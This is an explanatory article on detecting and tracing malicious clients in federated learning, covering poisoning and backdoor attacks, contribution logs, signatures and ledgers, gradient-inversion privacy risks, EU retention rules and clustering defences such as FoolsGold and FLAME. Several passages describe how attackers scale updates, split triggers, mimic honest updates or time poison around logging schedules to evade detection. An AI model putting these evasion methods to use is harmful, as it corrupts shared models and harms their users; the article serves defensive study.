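# Identifying malicious clients in federated learning: clustering defences, contribution records and forensic tracing

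## How federated learning works and what it means to attribute poisoning to a client

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the changes to a central server. The server combines them into a shared global model, which it sends out for further training. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, where typed messages and photographs are good training data but often too private or too large to copy to a data centre. By the time *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) surveyed the field, Google and Apple were using the method for their Gboard and QuickType keyboards, and researchers had proposed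 it for medical records and drug discovery.

The server never sees the training data, which appeals to the data's owners but leaves the server unable to check what a client trained on, or whether it trained at all. A client can send updates that corrupt the global model, which researchers call poisoning. Client attribution tries to identify the clients whose updates caused the corruption. This is harder than spotting unusual updates, because an honest client with unusual data sends them too.

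### One training round

A model can be treated here as a long list of numbers called parameters. In each round, the server picks some of the available clients and sends them the current global model. Each selected client trains the model on its own examples, adjusting the parameters in small steps to reduce the model's errors, and returns the result. The server averages the results and applies the average to the global model. According to Avent and colleagues, a typical phone application needs 500 to 10,000 rounds, with 50 to 5,000 devices in each.

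Write $w_t$ for the global model at the start of round $t$, and $w_t^{(i)}$ for the model that client $i$ has after local training. The client's update is the difference between them, $g_t^{(i)} = w_t^{(i)} - w_t$. In federated averaging (FedAvg), the algorithm that McMahan and colleagues proposed, the server weights each client by its share of the training examples:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{i \in C_t} \frac{n_i}{n}\, g_t^{(i)}$$

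Here $C_t$ is the set of clients selected in the round, $n_i$ is the number of examples client $i$ holds, and $n$ is the total over the selected clients. Some systems weight all clients equally or multiply the average by a learning rate.

Take a model with only two parameters, currently (1.00, 2.00), and three clients:

| Client | Examples | Weight | Update | Weighted update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
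| A | 100 | 0.2 | (+0.20, −0.10) | (+0.04, −0.02) |
| B | 300 | 0.6 | (+0.10, 0.00) | (+0.06, 0.00) |
| C | 100 | 0.2 | (−0.40, +0.60) | (−0.08, +0.12) |
| Sum | 500 | 1.0 | | (+0.02, +0.10) |

The new global model is (1.02, 2.10). If the server had left C out, A and B would have had weights of 0.25 and 0.75, and the new model would have been (1.125, 1.975). The second parameter rose only because the server included C's update.

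C could have had a larger effect on the global model by multiplying its update by five. This would have cancelled its weight of 0.2, so the whole of (−0.40, +0.60) would have entered the model. C could also have raised its weight by overstating its number of examples. Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, list clients that pass off a small dataset as a large one to collect rewards.

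The new model alone does not show any of this. Countless sets of three updates add up to (+0.02, +0.10), so attribution depends on what the server kept of the individual updates. But in the original design, McMahan and colleagues saw no reason to store updates after applying them. They noted that averaging works without knowing who sent each update, so clients could even report through an anonymising network such as Tor.

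### Why honest updates differ

If every client held a random sample from the same pool of data, honest updates would differ only by chance and C would look very suspicious. Such data are called independent and identically distributed (IID). Federated data are almost never IID, because clients draw their data from different distributions. Avent and colleagues sort the differences into several kinds. People write the same word with different slants and stroke widths. Some labels, such as "kangaroo", occur only in some places. The same label can cover inputs that look different, such as a parked car with and without snow on it. Identical inputs can also carry different labels, as when two users continue the same sentence with different words. Finally, some clients hold far more data than others. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026)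 give hospitals as an example of several differences combining. Patients with different diseases choose different hospitals, and large hospitals tend to have more data with fewer misdiagnoses.

These differences show up in the updates because each client adjusts the parameters to lower the error on its own examples. Suppose C is a hospital specialising in a rare disease, and the second parameter controls how readily the model predicts that disease. A and B hardly ever see a case, so their training leaves the parameter alone or lowers it, while C's training raises it. The table above would look exactly the same. The gap usually widens if clients make several passes over their data before sending their updates, because each moves closer to the model that best fits its own data.

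In *FLTracer*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) attribute the many false alarms of detectors that compare clients with one another to this variation. A false alarm harms the model as well as the client, because removing C removes the only cases of the rare disease. The comparison group also changes over time. Phones usually train at night, while charging, so updates come from different parts of the world at different hours.

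### A few institutions or many devices

Researchers distinguish cross-silo federated learning, where the clients are a few known organisations, from cross-device federated learning, where they are large numbers of phones or other devices. The figures below come from Avent and colleagues.

| | Cross-silo | Cross-device |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | typically 2 to 100 | up to 10 billion |
| Identity | the server can address each client by name | the server has no client identifiers |
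| Participation | a client may join every round | a client probably joins once |
| Reliability | few failures | 5% or more drop out of a round |

Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes a prototype language model from the US national laboratories Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. With three participants, the group is about as small as cross-silo learning gets. The laboratories keep their datasets in place and repeatedly exchange and average their model parameters under a signed memorandum. Deutsche Telekom's *Sovereign connectivity for medical research* (2026) describes a larger network, in which nine pharmaceutical companies train models for structural biology.

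Attribution means something different in each setting. With three laboratories, a flagged client is an institution with a contract and staff who can answer questions, and the server can compare the client's whole history. The stakes are also higher, because one bad client may supply a third of the average. With phones, the server may at best identify a device that connected once and will not return.

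### What poisoning aims at and how it gets in

Untargeted poisoning lowers the global model's overall accuracy, so somebody will probably notice it. For example, a client might reverse the sign of every number in its update, which moves the model away from what it would have learned from that client's data.

Targeted poisoning changes a model's output only for inputs the attacker chooses, called target inputs. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) includes an attack in which malicious clients trained on pictures of unripe bananas labelled "cucumber". A backdoor is a targeted attack that uses a trigger, a pattern the attacker can add to any input. In an example from Avent and colleagues, the attacker puts a small visual mark on training images of green cars and labels them "bird", and the trained model then labels any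 green car with that mark as a bird. Many papers use "targeted" and "backdoor" interchangeably. Because accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changes, both kinds of attack can stay hidden until someone encounters a target input, perhaps long after training has ended.

One way to attack is data poisoning, in which the client alters its training data and then trains exactly as instructed. It might copy its images of green cars, add the mark, label the copies "bird" and run the standard software. An audit of the training procedure would find nothing wrong, so the remaining evidence is the direction of the update, which pushes the model towards the wrong label.

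In update poisoning, the client alters the update it sends. Multiplying an update by a large factor makes it much longer than the others, and reversing its signs points it against them. To avoid standing out in these ways, some attackers compute an update that damages the model while staying close to what honest clients send. Others divide a trigger among several clients so that each trains on only a piece of it. A client can also combine data and update poisoning by training on marked images and then enlarging the resulting update.

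Every data-poisoning attack ends in an altered update, as Avent and colleagues point out, so a defence that could stop any bad update would also stop data poisoning. Poisoning the data may be less powerful than altering the update directly, but it needs less access, because an attacker can tamper with the data a client collects without touching the client's software.

### Limiting damage, flagging clients and tracing them

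Robust aggregation limits the damage from poisoning without necessarily identifying who caused it. The server replaces the average with a rule that a few extreme values cannot move far, such as the median of each parameter. In the three-client example, the median update is (+0.10, 0.00), and the model moves to (1.10, 2.00). The median excludes C's values even though nobody has determined that C did anything wrong. If C was the hospital with the rare disease, the model also loses what it could have learned from C's data.

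To flag clients during training, the server examines updates as they arrive, decides whether each sender is malicious and excludes those it flags. FLTracer, built by Zhang and colleagues, works this way. The server must decide before it knows of any harm, so its only evidence is the updates.

Tracing begins after someone finds a target input that the finished model misclassifies. The server then searches its stored updates for the clients responsible. Jia and colleagues designed FLForensics for this situation. Unlike the other two tasks, tracing starts from a specific known error, but by then the model may have been in use for months.

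Jia and colleagues present tracing as a complement to defences used during training, which often failed in their experiments when clients' data differed greatly or many clients were malicious. Operators may also need tracing because their platform has weak defences or none. Of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues compared, 11 offered no explicit security guarantee, and most relied on simple averaging.

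### Unusual, harmful, malicious

An accusation against a client can rest on any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that the client's update was unusual, meaning far from some comparison group, such as the other updates of that round or the client's own earlier ones. Innocent causes are common. Avent and colleagues mention software bugs that invert the pixels of a client's images, low-resolution cameras and users who accidentally mislabel things. Free-riders, clients that send noise or invented updates to save computing power, are dishonest and their updates may well stand out, but they want a good model that others have done the work of training.

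Saying that a client contributed to the harm is a causal claim. It means that without this client's updates, the misclassification would not have happened or would have been less likely. Removing C from the example and recomputing the average tests this for a single round. The test is much harder over a full training run, because a different model after round 10 changes what every client sends in every later round. Contribution also does not establish guilt. Jia and colleagues observed that honest clients with many examples of the attacker's label push the model towards that label on almost any input, so they appear to contribute to the misclassification.

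Malicious intent belongs to the person or organisation behind the client, and no analysis of parameters can measure it. A phone's owner may not know that it has malware. A hospital may have received mislabelled data from a supplier, or an intruder on the network may have changed its update on the way to the server. An operator can also attack deliberately and have no effect. Chen and colleagues found that several attacks that look strong in idealised simulations become ineffective when the server selects clients at random and the attacker controls only a few of them. Proof of intent must come from outside the training record, for example from examining the device.

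Papers on detection refer to "malicious clients". The term is accurate in their experiments, because the researchers choose which clients will attack and then check whether a method identifies them. A deployed system has no list of known attackers, and a statistical flag does not establish a client's motive, even if the method scored perfectly in simulation.

### Measures and the usual threat model

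Jia and colleagues use four measures that recur across this literature:

- Detection accuracy is the share of all clients that a method classifies correctly.
- The false positive rate is the share of honest clients that it flags as malicious.
- The false negative rate is the share of malicious clients that it misses. Some papers give the true positive rate instead, which is 100% minus this figure.
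- The attack success rate is the share of target inputs to which the poisoned model gives the attacker's label.

A method's false positive and false negative rates, and the number of malicious clients in the test, deserve more attention than its detection accuracy. Suppose that 20 of 100 clients are malicious, and that a method flags 18 of them along with 8 of the 80 honest clients. Its false negative and false positive rates are both 10%, and its detection accuracy is 90%. With the same error rates and 1,000 clients, of whom 10 are malicious, the method would flag 9 malicious clients and 99 honest ones. Its detection accuracy would still be 90%, but 11 out of 12 flagged clients would be honest. A method that flagged nobody would have an accuracy of 99%.

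The attack success rate describes the model but doesn't identify who poisoned it. It can vary widely from round to round, so Chen and colleagues average it over the last tenth of training.

Most of this research shares a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker can do, in which the server is honest and the adversary controls some of the clients. Zhang and colleagues let the adversary control the data, code and timing of up to half of the clients, with full knowledge of the detection method. Jia and colleagues make 20% of clients malicious by default. Chen and colleagues consider high shares unrealistic, since breaking into devices on a large scale is expensive, and argue for 1% to 10%. That range suits phones but not a group of three laboratories, where a single malicious client is a third of the total.

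The adversary may break into genuine clients or add fake ones. Sybil clients are several client identities run by one operator. The number of Sybil clients matters because many detection methods treat the majority's behaviour as normal. Sybil clients also limit what a correct flag can establish, because ten flagged identities may belong to ten attackers or to one.

The usual model also assumes that the server can read each update separately. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of a group's updates, would prevent this. It assumes too that the server keeps honest records. A dishonest server could invent clients or alter what it stored about real ones, and an accused client could dispute those records only with its own.

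## What the server must log, and what the log costs

Tracing depends on records the server made during training. When somebody finds a target input months later, a phone may have left the network, and few clients have reason to keep their old updates. The server's operator therefore has to decide what to save before knowing whether anything went wrong. The saved records take up storage, and an intruder could steal them.

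### The fields of a contribution record

A contribution record is the stored evidence of what each client sent, when, and how it entered the global model. A usable record has seven fields.

| Field | What an investigator can work out from it |
|---|---|
| Client identifier, stable across rounds | which updates came from the same client |
| Round number | when the client sent the update, and what else arrived then |
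| Global model version | the parameters from which the client started training |
| The update itself | which parameters the client tried to move, and how far |
| Aggregation weight | how much of the update entered the average |
| List of selected clients | who took part, including clients whose updates the server did not save |
| Filtering applied | whether the server rejected or shortened the update |

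A client's update is of little use without the global model it started from, because the same parameter change can make a misclassification more likely early in training and less likely later. FLForensics therefore saves both in selected training rounds, called checkpoints, and uses them to estimate how far each client pushed the model towards the wrong label. It also needs the list of selected clients. It does not use the aggregation weights or the filter's decisions, because Jia and colleagues score each client as if the server had applied only that client's update.

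Those two fields matter when an investigator claims that a client contributed to the harm. Suppose a filter rejected client C's update in round 40. The update may still have pointed towards the attacker's label, which is evidence about C, but it did not reach the model in that round. An investigator who did not know about the rejection would count the update as part of the damage.

With all seven fields, an investigator can also replay a round. In the three-client example, the stored updates and weights should reproduce the new model, (1.02, 2.10). If the recomputed model differs from the one the server sent out next, the record is wrong or incomplete.

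The client identifier is the hardest field to get from phones. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) proposes FedMAST, a detector that accumulates evidence over a client's repeated appearances and so needs stable identifiers. Pseudonyms are enough, because the server only has to link updates from the same phone, not identify its owner. Google's production system for Android did not have even pseudonyms when *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) described it. Devices took part anonymously, and the server relied on a check built into Android that the device and the app were genuine.

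The same system wrote nothing about a round to permanent storage until it had combined all the updates. Its designers saw this as a security benefit, because it left no stored individual updates for an intruder in the data centre to steal. They did log events such as failed uploads, along with the phone model and software version, which helps engineers diagnose faults but would not let them trace a backdoor to a client. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (2021) describes a system that does store each device's results. Its designers accepted the larger attack surface because the devices sent back little information, but conceded that the problem is more pressing in federated learning. Under secure aggregation, the server never has the individual updates to store.

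Together, the fields other than the update and the model take about 100 bytes per client per round, or 15 MB for 100 clients over 1,500 rounds. A server can therefore log participation in every round even if it saves updates in only a few. An investigator can then tell a client with a clean history from one with no stored history.

### Working out the storage

The storage for the updates is a simple product:

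$$\text{bytes} = K \times m \times P \times b$$

Here $K$ is the number of checkpoints, $m$ the number of clients saved at each, $P$ the number of parameters and $b$ the bytes per parameter.

Jia and colleagues presented FLForensics at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. In their main experiment, 100 clients trained ResNet-20, an image classifier, for 1,500 rounds on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The server saved a checkpoint every tenth round, 150 in all. ResNet-20 has about 0.27 million parameters of 4 bytes each, so one update takes 1.08 MB and the 15,000 saved updates take 16.2 billion bytes. That agrees with the reported 15.22 GB if a gigabyte means 2³⁰ bytes, since the total is then 15.1 GB and rounding in the parameter count explains the rest. The 150 global models add only about 1%.

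The same calculation works for the classifier trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two sets of small greyscale images. It has about 140,000 parameters, so 200 checkpoints of 100 clients take up 10.43 GB, exactly the reported figure. A small text model for Sentiment140, a collection of tweets, needed 3.02 GB for 150 checkpoints.

Their figure for ImageNet-Fruits, a set of larger photographs, is harder to reconcile with the network they name, ResNet-50. They report 22.20 GB for 100 checkpoints of 40 clients, which is about 1.5 million parameters per update. A standard ResNet-50 has roughly 24 million parameters and would need about 350 GB, so anyone budgeting for a full-sized one should use the larger number.

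The amount of data to log is different for modern language models. Clients often train only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, and leave the large model fixed. The table is for 100 clients, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment, and a gigabyte is a billion bytes.

| What the clients train | One update | 150 checkpoints | All 1,500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 0.27 million parameters at 4 bytes | 1.08 MB | 16.2 GB | 162 GB |
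| Adapter, 10 million parameters at 2 bytes | 20 MB | 300 GB | 3 TB |
| Full model, 7 billion parameters at 2 bytes | 14 GB | 210 TB | 2,100 TB |

An ordinary disk can hold 150 checkpoints of the adapter, but it can hold that many of the full model only if there are few clients. Three laboratories training the full model together would fill 6.3 TB with 150 checkpoints. Phone networks have many clients but small models. Bonawitz and colleagues report that a round typically involves a few hundred devices, with updates of at most tens of megabytes. If 300 devices send 10 MB each in 1,000 rounds, the complete log is 3 TB, which a company running such a network can easily afford, so cost is not the reason phone systems don't log updates.

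### What sparse logging misses

Jia and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with fewer checkpoints. All 100 clients took part in every round, and the 20 malicious ones always attacked. The last column of the table is a separate calculation of the chance that a client would be missing from the whole log if the server selected it in only 1% of rounds.

| Checkpoints | Storage | False positive rate | False negative rate | Chance of absence at 1% participation |
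|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 GB | 3.8% | 0% | 90% |
| 50 | about 5 GB | 0% | 0% | 61% |
| 150 | 15.22 GB | 0% | 0% | 22% |

With 10 checkpoints, FLForensics found every malicious client but also flagged 3 of the 80 honest ones. With 50 it made no mistakes, so the other 100 checkpoints did not improve its accuracy in this test.

If the server saves updates only at $K$ checkpoints, it can miss many clients that take part only occasionally. A client selected with probability $p$ in each round is absent from every checkpoint with probability $(1-p)^K$. For $p = 0.01$ and $K = 150$, this is $0.99^{150}$, or about 22%. Another 34% of clients would appear exactly once. Attackers are as likely to be missing as other clients, and later analysis cannot find them if the server never saved their updates.

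Jia and colleagues tested partial participation, and FLForensics made no errors even when the server selected only 10% of clients per round. But they saved every round in that test, so a client with a 10% chance of selection appears in about 150 of the 1,500 saved rounds, as many as in the main experiment. If the server had saved every tenth round, the client would have appeared in about 15 saved rounds. The result with 10 checkpoints suggests that 15 might be nearly enough, but in that experiment all the clients appeared in the same rounds, which makes them easier to compare.

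When few clients take part in each round, saving every round need not mean storing more updates. Ten clients in each of 1,500 rounds send 15,000 updates, the same number as 100 clients at 150 checkpoints, and only the global models take more space. It therefore makes more sense to size the log by how often each client appears in it than by the number of checkpoints. At 1% participation, the average client appears 15 times in a full log of 1,500 rounds, and the chance that a given client never appears is below one in a million.

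If the server saves rounds on a fixed schedule, such as every tenth round, an attacker who knows the schedule can send honest updates in those rounds and poisoned ones in the rest. The server can prevent this by deciding at random whether to save each round, after that round's updates have arrived.

### Saving less of each update

The server can also keep every round but store less of each update. These are the sizes for the ResNet-20 experiment:

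| Record | One update | 15,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Full update | 1.08 MB | 16.2 GB |
| Each value rounded to 8 bits | 0.27 MB | 4.1 GB |
| Signs only | 34 kB | 0.5 GB |
| 1,000 random projections | 4 kB | 60 MB |
| Final layer only | 2.6 kB | 39 MB |
| 28 summary features | 112 bytes | 1.7 MB |
| The client's reported loss | 4 bytes | 60 kB |

Rounding to 8 bits is the safest way to shrink the log, though it can erase very small changes, and an attack may consist of many of them. Keeping only the signs records the direction each parameter moved but not how far. If C multiplies its update by five, the signs stay the same, so the log would not show the most obvious form of update poisoning. FLTracer uses signs but combines them with other features of the update.

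Logging only a classifier's final layer can miss an attack, even though that layer is tiny and turns the earlier layers' output into a label. Zhang and colleagues built an attack that alters only the earlier layers, which extract features from the image, so a log of the final layer would contain no trace of the manipulation. Subramanian and colleagues also cite attacks that concentrate the poison in the few layers that matter most to the backdoor. An operator who logs only some layers has to assume that attackers will learn which ones.

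Random projections spread the loss over the whole update. The server multiplies the update $u$ by a fixed random matrix $R$ with, say, 1,000 rows, so that each stored number is a random mixture of all 270,000 parameters. With suitable scaling, lengths and angles survive approximately:

$$\langle Ru, Rv \rangle \approx \langle u, v \rangle, \qquad \text{typical error} \approx \frac{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}{\sqrt{1000}}$$

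The error is about 3% of the product of the two lengths. Updates that were close together stay close together, and an investigator who computes a direction months later can project it with the same matrix and compare it with the stored numbers. Any effect smaller than the error is lost, such as a backdoor that accounts for 1% of an update's direction in a given round, and nobody can replay the round exactly from the stored numbers. The matrix must stay secret, because a client that knew it could design a harmful update whose projection looks ordinary.

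FedMAST reduces each update to 28 numbers, including its length, its distance from the round's average and how much of the change falls in the last layers. These numbers are enough to judge whether an update was unusual, but not to calculate whether it pushed the model towards the error on a target input discovered later, so a log like this cannot support a claim that a client caused that error.

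Of the records in the table, the loss takes the fewest resources to log. It is a measure of error that each client computes on its own data. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) flags clients whose reported losses change erratically, and in its experiment this method caught a client that was manipulating its reports. But because clients report their own losses, the loss record would show no sign of an attack if a client sent a poisoned update with a plausible loss.

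### Signatures, hashes and ledgers

A hospital that faces expulsion from a network may not be willing to share the usual assumption that the server is honest.

Replaying the round is a weak safeguard. Suppose the server changes C's stored update from (−0.40, +0.60) to (−0.40, +1.10) to make it look more extreme. The recomputed model would be (1.02, 2.20) instead of (1.02, 2.10), and the other clients could notice. But the server can hide the change by also altering A's entry from (+0.20, −0.10) to (+0.20, −0.60), which restores the original sum.

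Digital signatures prevent this. Each client signs its update with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the client's public key. C can no longer plausibly deny having sent (−0.40, +0.60) unless it says that somebody took its key, and the server cannot produce C's signature for (−0.40, +1.10). The signed message has to include the round number and the global model version. Otherwise, the server could present an update that C signed in round 3 as C's contribution to round 300.

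A server can use hash commitments to show that it has not changed its log since a given time. A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long, and nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same fingerprint. If the server publishes a fingerprint of all the updates at the end of a round, it cannot alter an update later without causing a detectable mismatch, even if it publishes nothing else. However, the server may have logged false entries before it published the fingerprint, and the commitment would not reveal this.

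In an append-only ledger, each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. An operator who holds the only copy can still rebuild the whole chain or cut off its end. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) discusses similar attacks in its design for a Google system. In a rollback attack, an operator returns part of the system to an earlier state. In a forking attack, the operator runs several copies, each of which behaves as if it were the only one, and could use them to show different histories to different clients. Participants can protect themselves by keeping copies of the latest fingerprint and comparing them. They should also get a signed receipt for each update, which would expose a server that left an entry out.

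Eichner and colleagues designed their ledger to protect clients' privacy by controlling which programs may process their encrypted uploads. Each upload carries a complete list of the computations that may ever use it, and the code that enforces the list runs in a sealed-off part of the processor that the operator cannot inspect. To trace a backdoor, an operator would need to have declared the tracing program in advance. Clients would also have to accept a program whose output names individual clients, even though the system is mainly meant to release only aggregates that reveal almost nothing about any one device.

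These techniques establish, at most, who sent what. A valid signature shows that someone with C's key sent this update for this round. Malware on C's computer could have used the key, and a dishonest server can invent clients and give them keys. The signature also contains no information about the training data. A hospital's signature would be equally valid whether it mislabelled its scans by accident or on purpose.

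### Why stored updates are sensitive

Updates contain information about the data that produced them, sometimes enough to recover it exactly. The simplest case is a layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$. When a client takes one training step on a single example, the changes to row $j$ of the weights and to the matching bias share a common factor $c_j$:

$$\Delta W_j = c_j\, x, \qquad \Delta b_j = c_j$$

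Dividing the change in the row by the change in the bias gives the client's input. If the row changed by (−0.06, −0.10) and the bias by −0.02, the input was (3, 5).

When a batch contains many examples, their changes add up and an attacker has to separate them. *GUIDE* (2025) describes one approach, in which the attacker guesses the data, computes the update that guess would have produced, and adjusts the guess until the computed update matches the real one. Some attackers get sharper results by restricting the guesses to images that a generative model can produce, but they need data similar to the victim's to train that model.

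Large batches protect clients' data less than they used to. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, recovered 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128 from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They did this by passively observing a single round of honest training. Their clients used FedSGD, in which each client sends the result of one training step. In federated averaging, a client takes many steps before sending its update, which mixes the contributions of individual examples, so these percentages do not carry over directly to an ordinary log.

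A log can help an attacker reconstruct a client's training data, though. Reconstruction requires the global model the client started from, which a good contribution record includes. The log also covers many rounds, and *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) cites attacks that combine leakage from several rounds, as well as others that recover text from language models. Storing only adapters does not remove the risk, since *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) applies reconstruction attacks to image models whose clients train only small adapters.

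Jia and colleagues consider an attacker who takes over the server. If this happens before training, the log adds no risk, because the attacker can save every update as it arrives. If it happens after training, the log does add risk, because it holds updates that would otherwise no longer exist. They do not discuss a takeover during training, when the attacker could collect later updates without the log but could get earlier ones only from the saved checkpoints.

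The operator can reduce the risk by encrypting the log and giving the key to somebody else, such as an auditor who releases it only when a client or user reports a target input. The log can still be used for tracing, but encrypting it hinders methods that need the history during training, including those that *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) and others use to repair a poisoned model from stored updates.

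### What the law requires on retention

Under the European Union's AI Act, high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring and in many medical devices, must be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). Mishcon's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists the purposes of these logs, which are to identify risks and substantial modifications, to support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and to monitor its operation. Article 12 does not mention clients' training updates. An operator might argue that further federated training can amount to a substantial modification and should leave some record, but even that would not create a duty to keep each client's update.

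According to the legal text in activemind.legal's *Article 19*, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, says otherwise. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* guide gives the same minimum for organisations that use another provider's system.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act in July, sets their start date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems put on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

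By contrast, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets an operator keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires. It sets no fixed period. Whether a stored update is personal data depends on whether someone could reasonably link it to a person. Reconstruction attacks strengthen the argument that it is personal data, particularly for a phone whose updates come from one owner's messages. A hospital's updates carry the hospital's identifier, but an attacker might recover patients' scans from them.

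An operator therefore cannot cite the AI Act's six months as a reason for keeping updates, and must justify the retention period by the purpose of tracing. This is difficult because nobody knows in advance when a target input will appear. A network that deletes its updates after six months cannot use them to trace a backdoor that a doctor notices in the seventh. Participation lists and signed fingerprints reveal much less than updates do, so keeping them longer is easier to justify, but a fingerprint is useful only while someone still has the update to check against it.

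## Clustering client updates within a training round

At the end of a round, the server holds one update from each selected client. It can look for poisoning by sorting those updates into groups and deciding which group to distrust. Most defences of this kind follow the same five steps:

1. Choose features, the numbers that will represent each update.
2. Choose a distance, which measures how far apart two updates are.
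3. Run a clustering algorithm, which puts nearby updates into the same group.
4. Decide which groups are malicious.
5. Exclude the clients in those groups from the average, or reduce their weight.

The fourth step causes most of the problems. A clustering algorithm can split 20 clients into groups of 14 and 6, but it doesn't identify which group is malicious. The server needs a further assumption to conclude that the 6 are attackers, and researchers have proposed assumptions that contradict each other.

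### Features and distances

Clustering on the whole update uses everything the client sent, but across hundreds of thousands of parameters, the small differences between honest clients add up and can hide a malicious change to a few parameters. Some designs therefore use only the final layer, which produces the label scores, but this misses attacks on earlier layers, such as the attack introduced in the FLTracer paper.

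Another option is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the round's updates vary most. The server keeps the top two directions and replaces each update with two coordinates:

$$p_i = V^\top g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is client $i$'s update and the two columns of $V$ are the chosen directions. If the attackers' updates differ strongly from the rest, that difference is likely to dominate the variation and so remain after the reduction. RFLBAT, a defence that *Venomancer* (2024) describes, runs k-means on updates reduced in this way. The reduced coordinates miss any change at right angles to both directions, but that change still enters the global model when the server averages the full updates.

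Most designs compare updates using either Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two updates, or cosine similarity, which depends only on their directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for updates that point the same way, 0 for updates at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity.

In the three-client example, A's update (+0.20, −0.10) and B's update (+0.10, 0.00) have a cosine similarity of 0.89. C's update (−0.40, +0.60) has a cosine similarity of −0.87 with A's. If C multiplies its update by five, that similarity does not change, but the Euclidean distance between A's and C's updates grows from 0.92 to 3.80. A server that clusters by cosine distance therefore has to handle enlarged updates separately, for example by scaling them down.

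### Three clustering algorithms

K-means requires the number of clusters in advance, and poisoning defences usually set it to two. The algorithm places two centres among the updates, assigns each client's update to the nearer centre, and moves each centre to the average of its assigned updates. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. It returns two clusters even when every client is honest.

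DBSCAN groups clients whose updates lie in crowded regions. The operator sets a radius and a minimum number of clients. A client with at least that many clients within the radius, counting itself, forms a cluster with its neighbours. The cluster then expands to the neighbours of every member that also meets the minimum. DBSCAN labels clients outside every cluster as noise. It can find one cluster, several or none, so it need not split an honest round in two. However, a poor choice of radius can merge attackers with honest clients or turn honest clients into noise. Attackers can also exploit the way clusters expand by sending a chain of updates that leads in small steps from the honest group to a harmful one.

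HDBSCAN doesn't need a fixed radius. It links clients through the shortest available distances to find how groups merge as the radius grows, then keeps the groups that persist over a wide range of radii. The operator mainly has to choose a minimum cluster size. FLForensics also uses HDBSCAN, but on influence scores calculated after training.

### Two opposed rules for labelling the groups

Under what can be called the majority rule, the server trusts the largest cluster of clients and treats all others as malicious. This assumes that most clients are honest and that honest clients send similar updates. Under the similarity rule, the server instead distrusts clients whose updates are too similar. This assumes that honest clients send different updates because their data differ, while attackers send similar ones because they share a goal.

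Shen, Tople and Saxena (2016), in *Auror*, used an early form of the majority rule. Auror examines the uploaded values one parameter at a time over several early rounds:

1. For each parameter, it splits the clients' values into two clusters with k-means.
2. If the two centres are further apart than a set threshold, it counts the parameter as indicative of an attack.
3. For each indicative parameter, it marks the clients in the smaller cluster as suspicious.
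4. It declares a client malicious if the client is suspicious on more than a set share of the indicative parameters.

The threshold in the second step lets Auror ignore the small splits that k-means finds among honest clients. Without a defence, the attacks in *Auror* had a 99% success rate on standard datasets of handwritten digits and traffic signs.

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) introduced the similarity rule in a defence called FoolsGold. It gives a client less weight the more closely that client resembles its nearest match, without forming explicit clusters. It compares the sums of clients' updates over all rounds so far, because honest clients may resemble each other once by chance but attackers with a common goal should do so repeatedly.

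Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the summed updates of clients $i$ and $j$, and let $v_i$ be client $i$'s highest similarity to anyone else. An honest client may happen to lie fairly close to a pair of attackers, so FoolsGold reduces $s_{ij}$ by the factor $v_i / v_j$ whenever $v_j$ is larger than $v_i$. It then computes a weight for each client,

$$\alpha_i = 1 - \max_{j \neq i} s_{ij}$$

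and divides all the weights by the largest, so that the most distinctive client has a weight of 1. A final step pushes the weights towards the extremes:

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \ln\!\left(\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\right) + 0.5, \quad \text{limited to the range 0 to 1}$$

With this setting, a client whose weight was below about 0.38 has no influence on the model, and one whose weight was above about 0.62 has full influence. FoolsGold also weights the parameters by their importance to the model's output before comparing clients. The method is suited to groups of attackers, because a lone attacker has no accomplice to resemble.

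*FLAME* (2021) returned to the majority rule. The server computes the cosine distance between every pair of whole updates and runs HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of N/2 + 1, where N is the number of clients in the round. Two clusters cannot both be that large, so the algorithm returns one majority cluster and marks the other clients as noise. The server drops those clients, shortens unusually long updates, averages the rest and adds small random values to the result to weaken any remaining backdoor.

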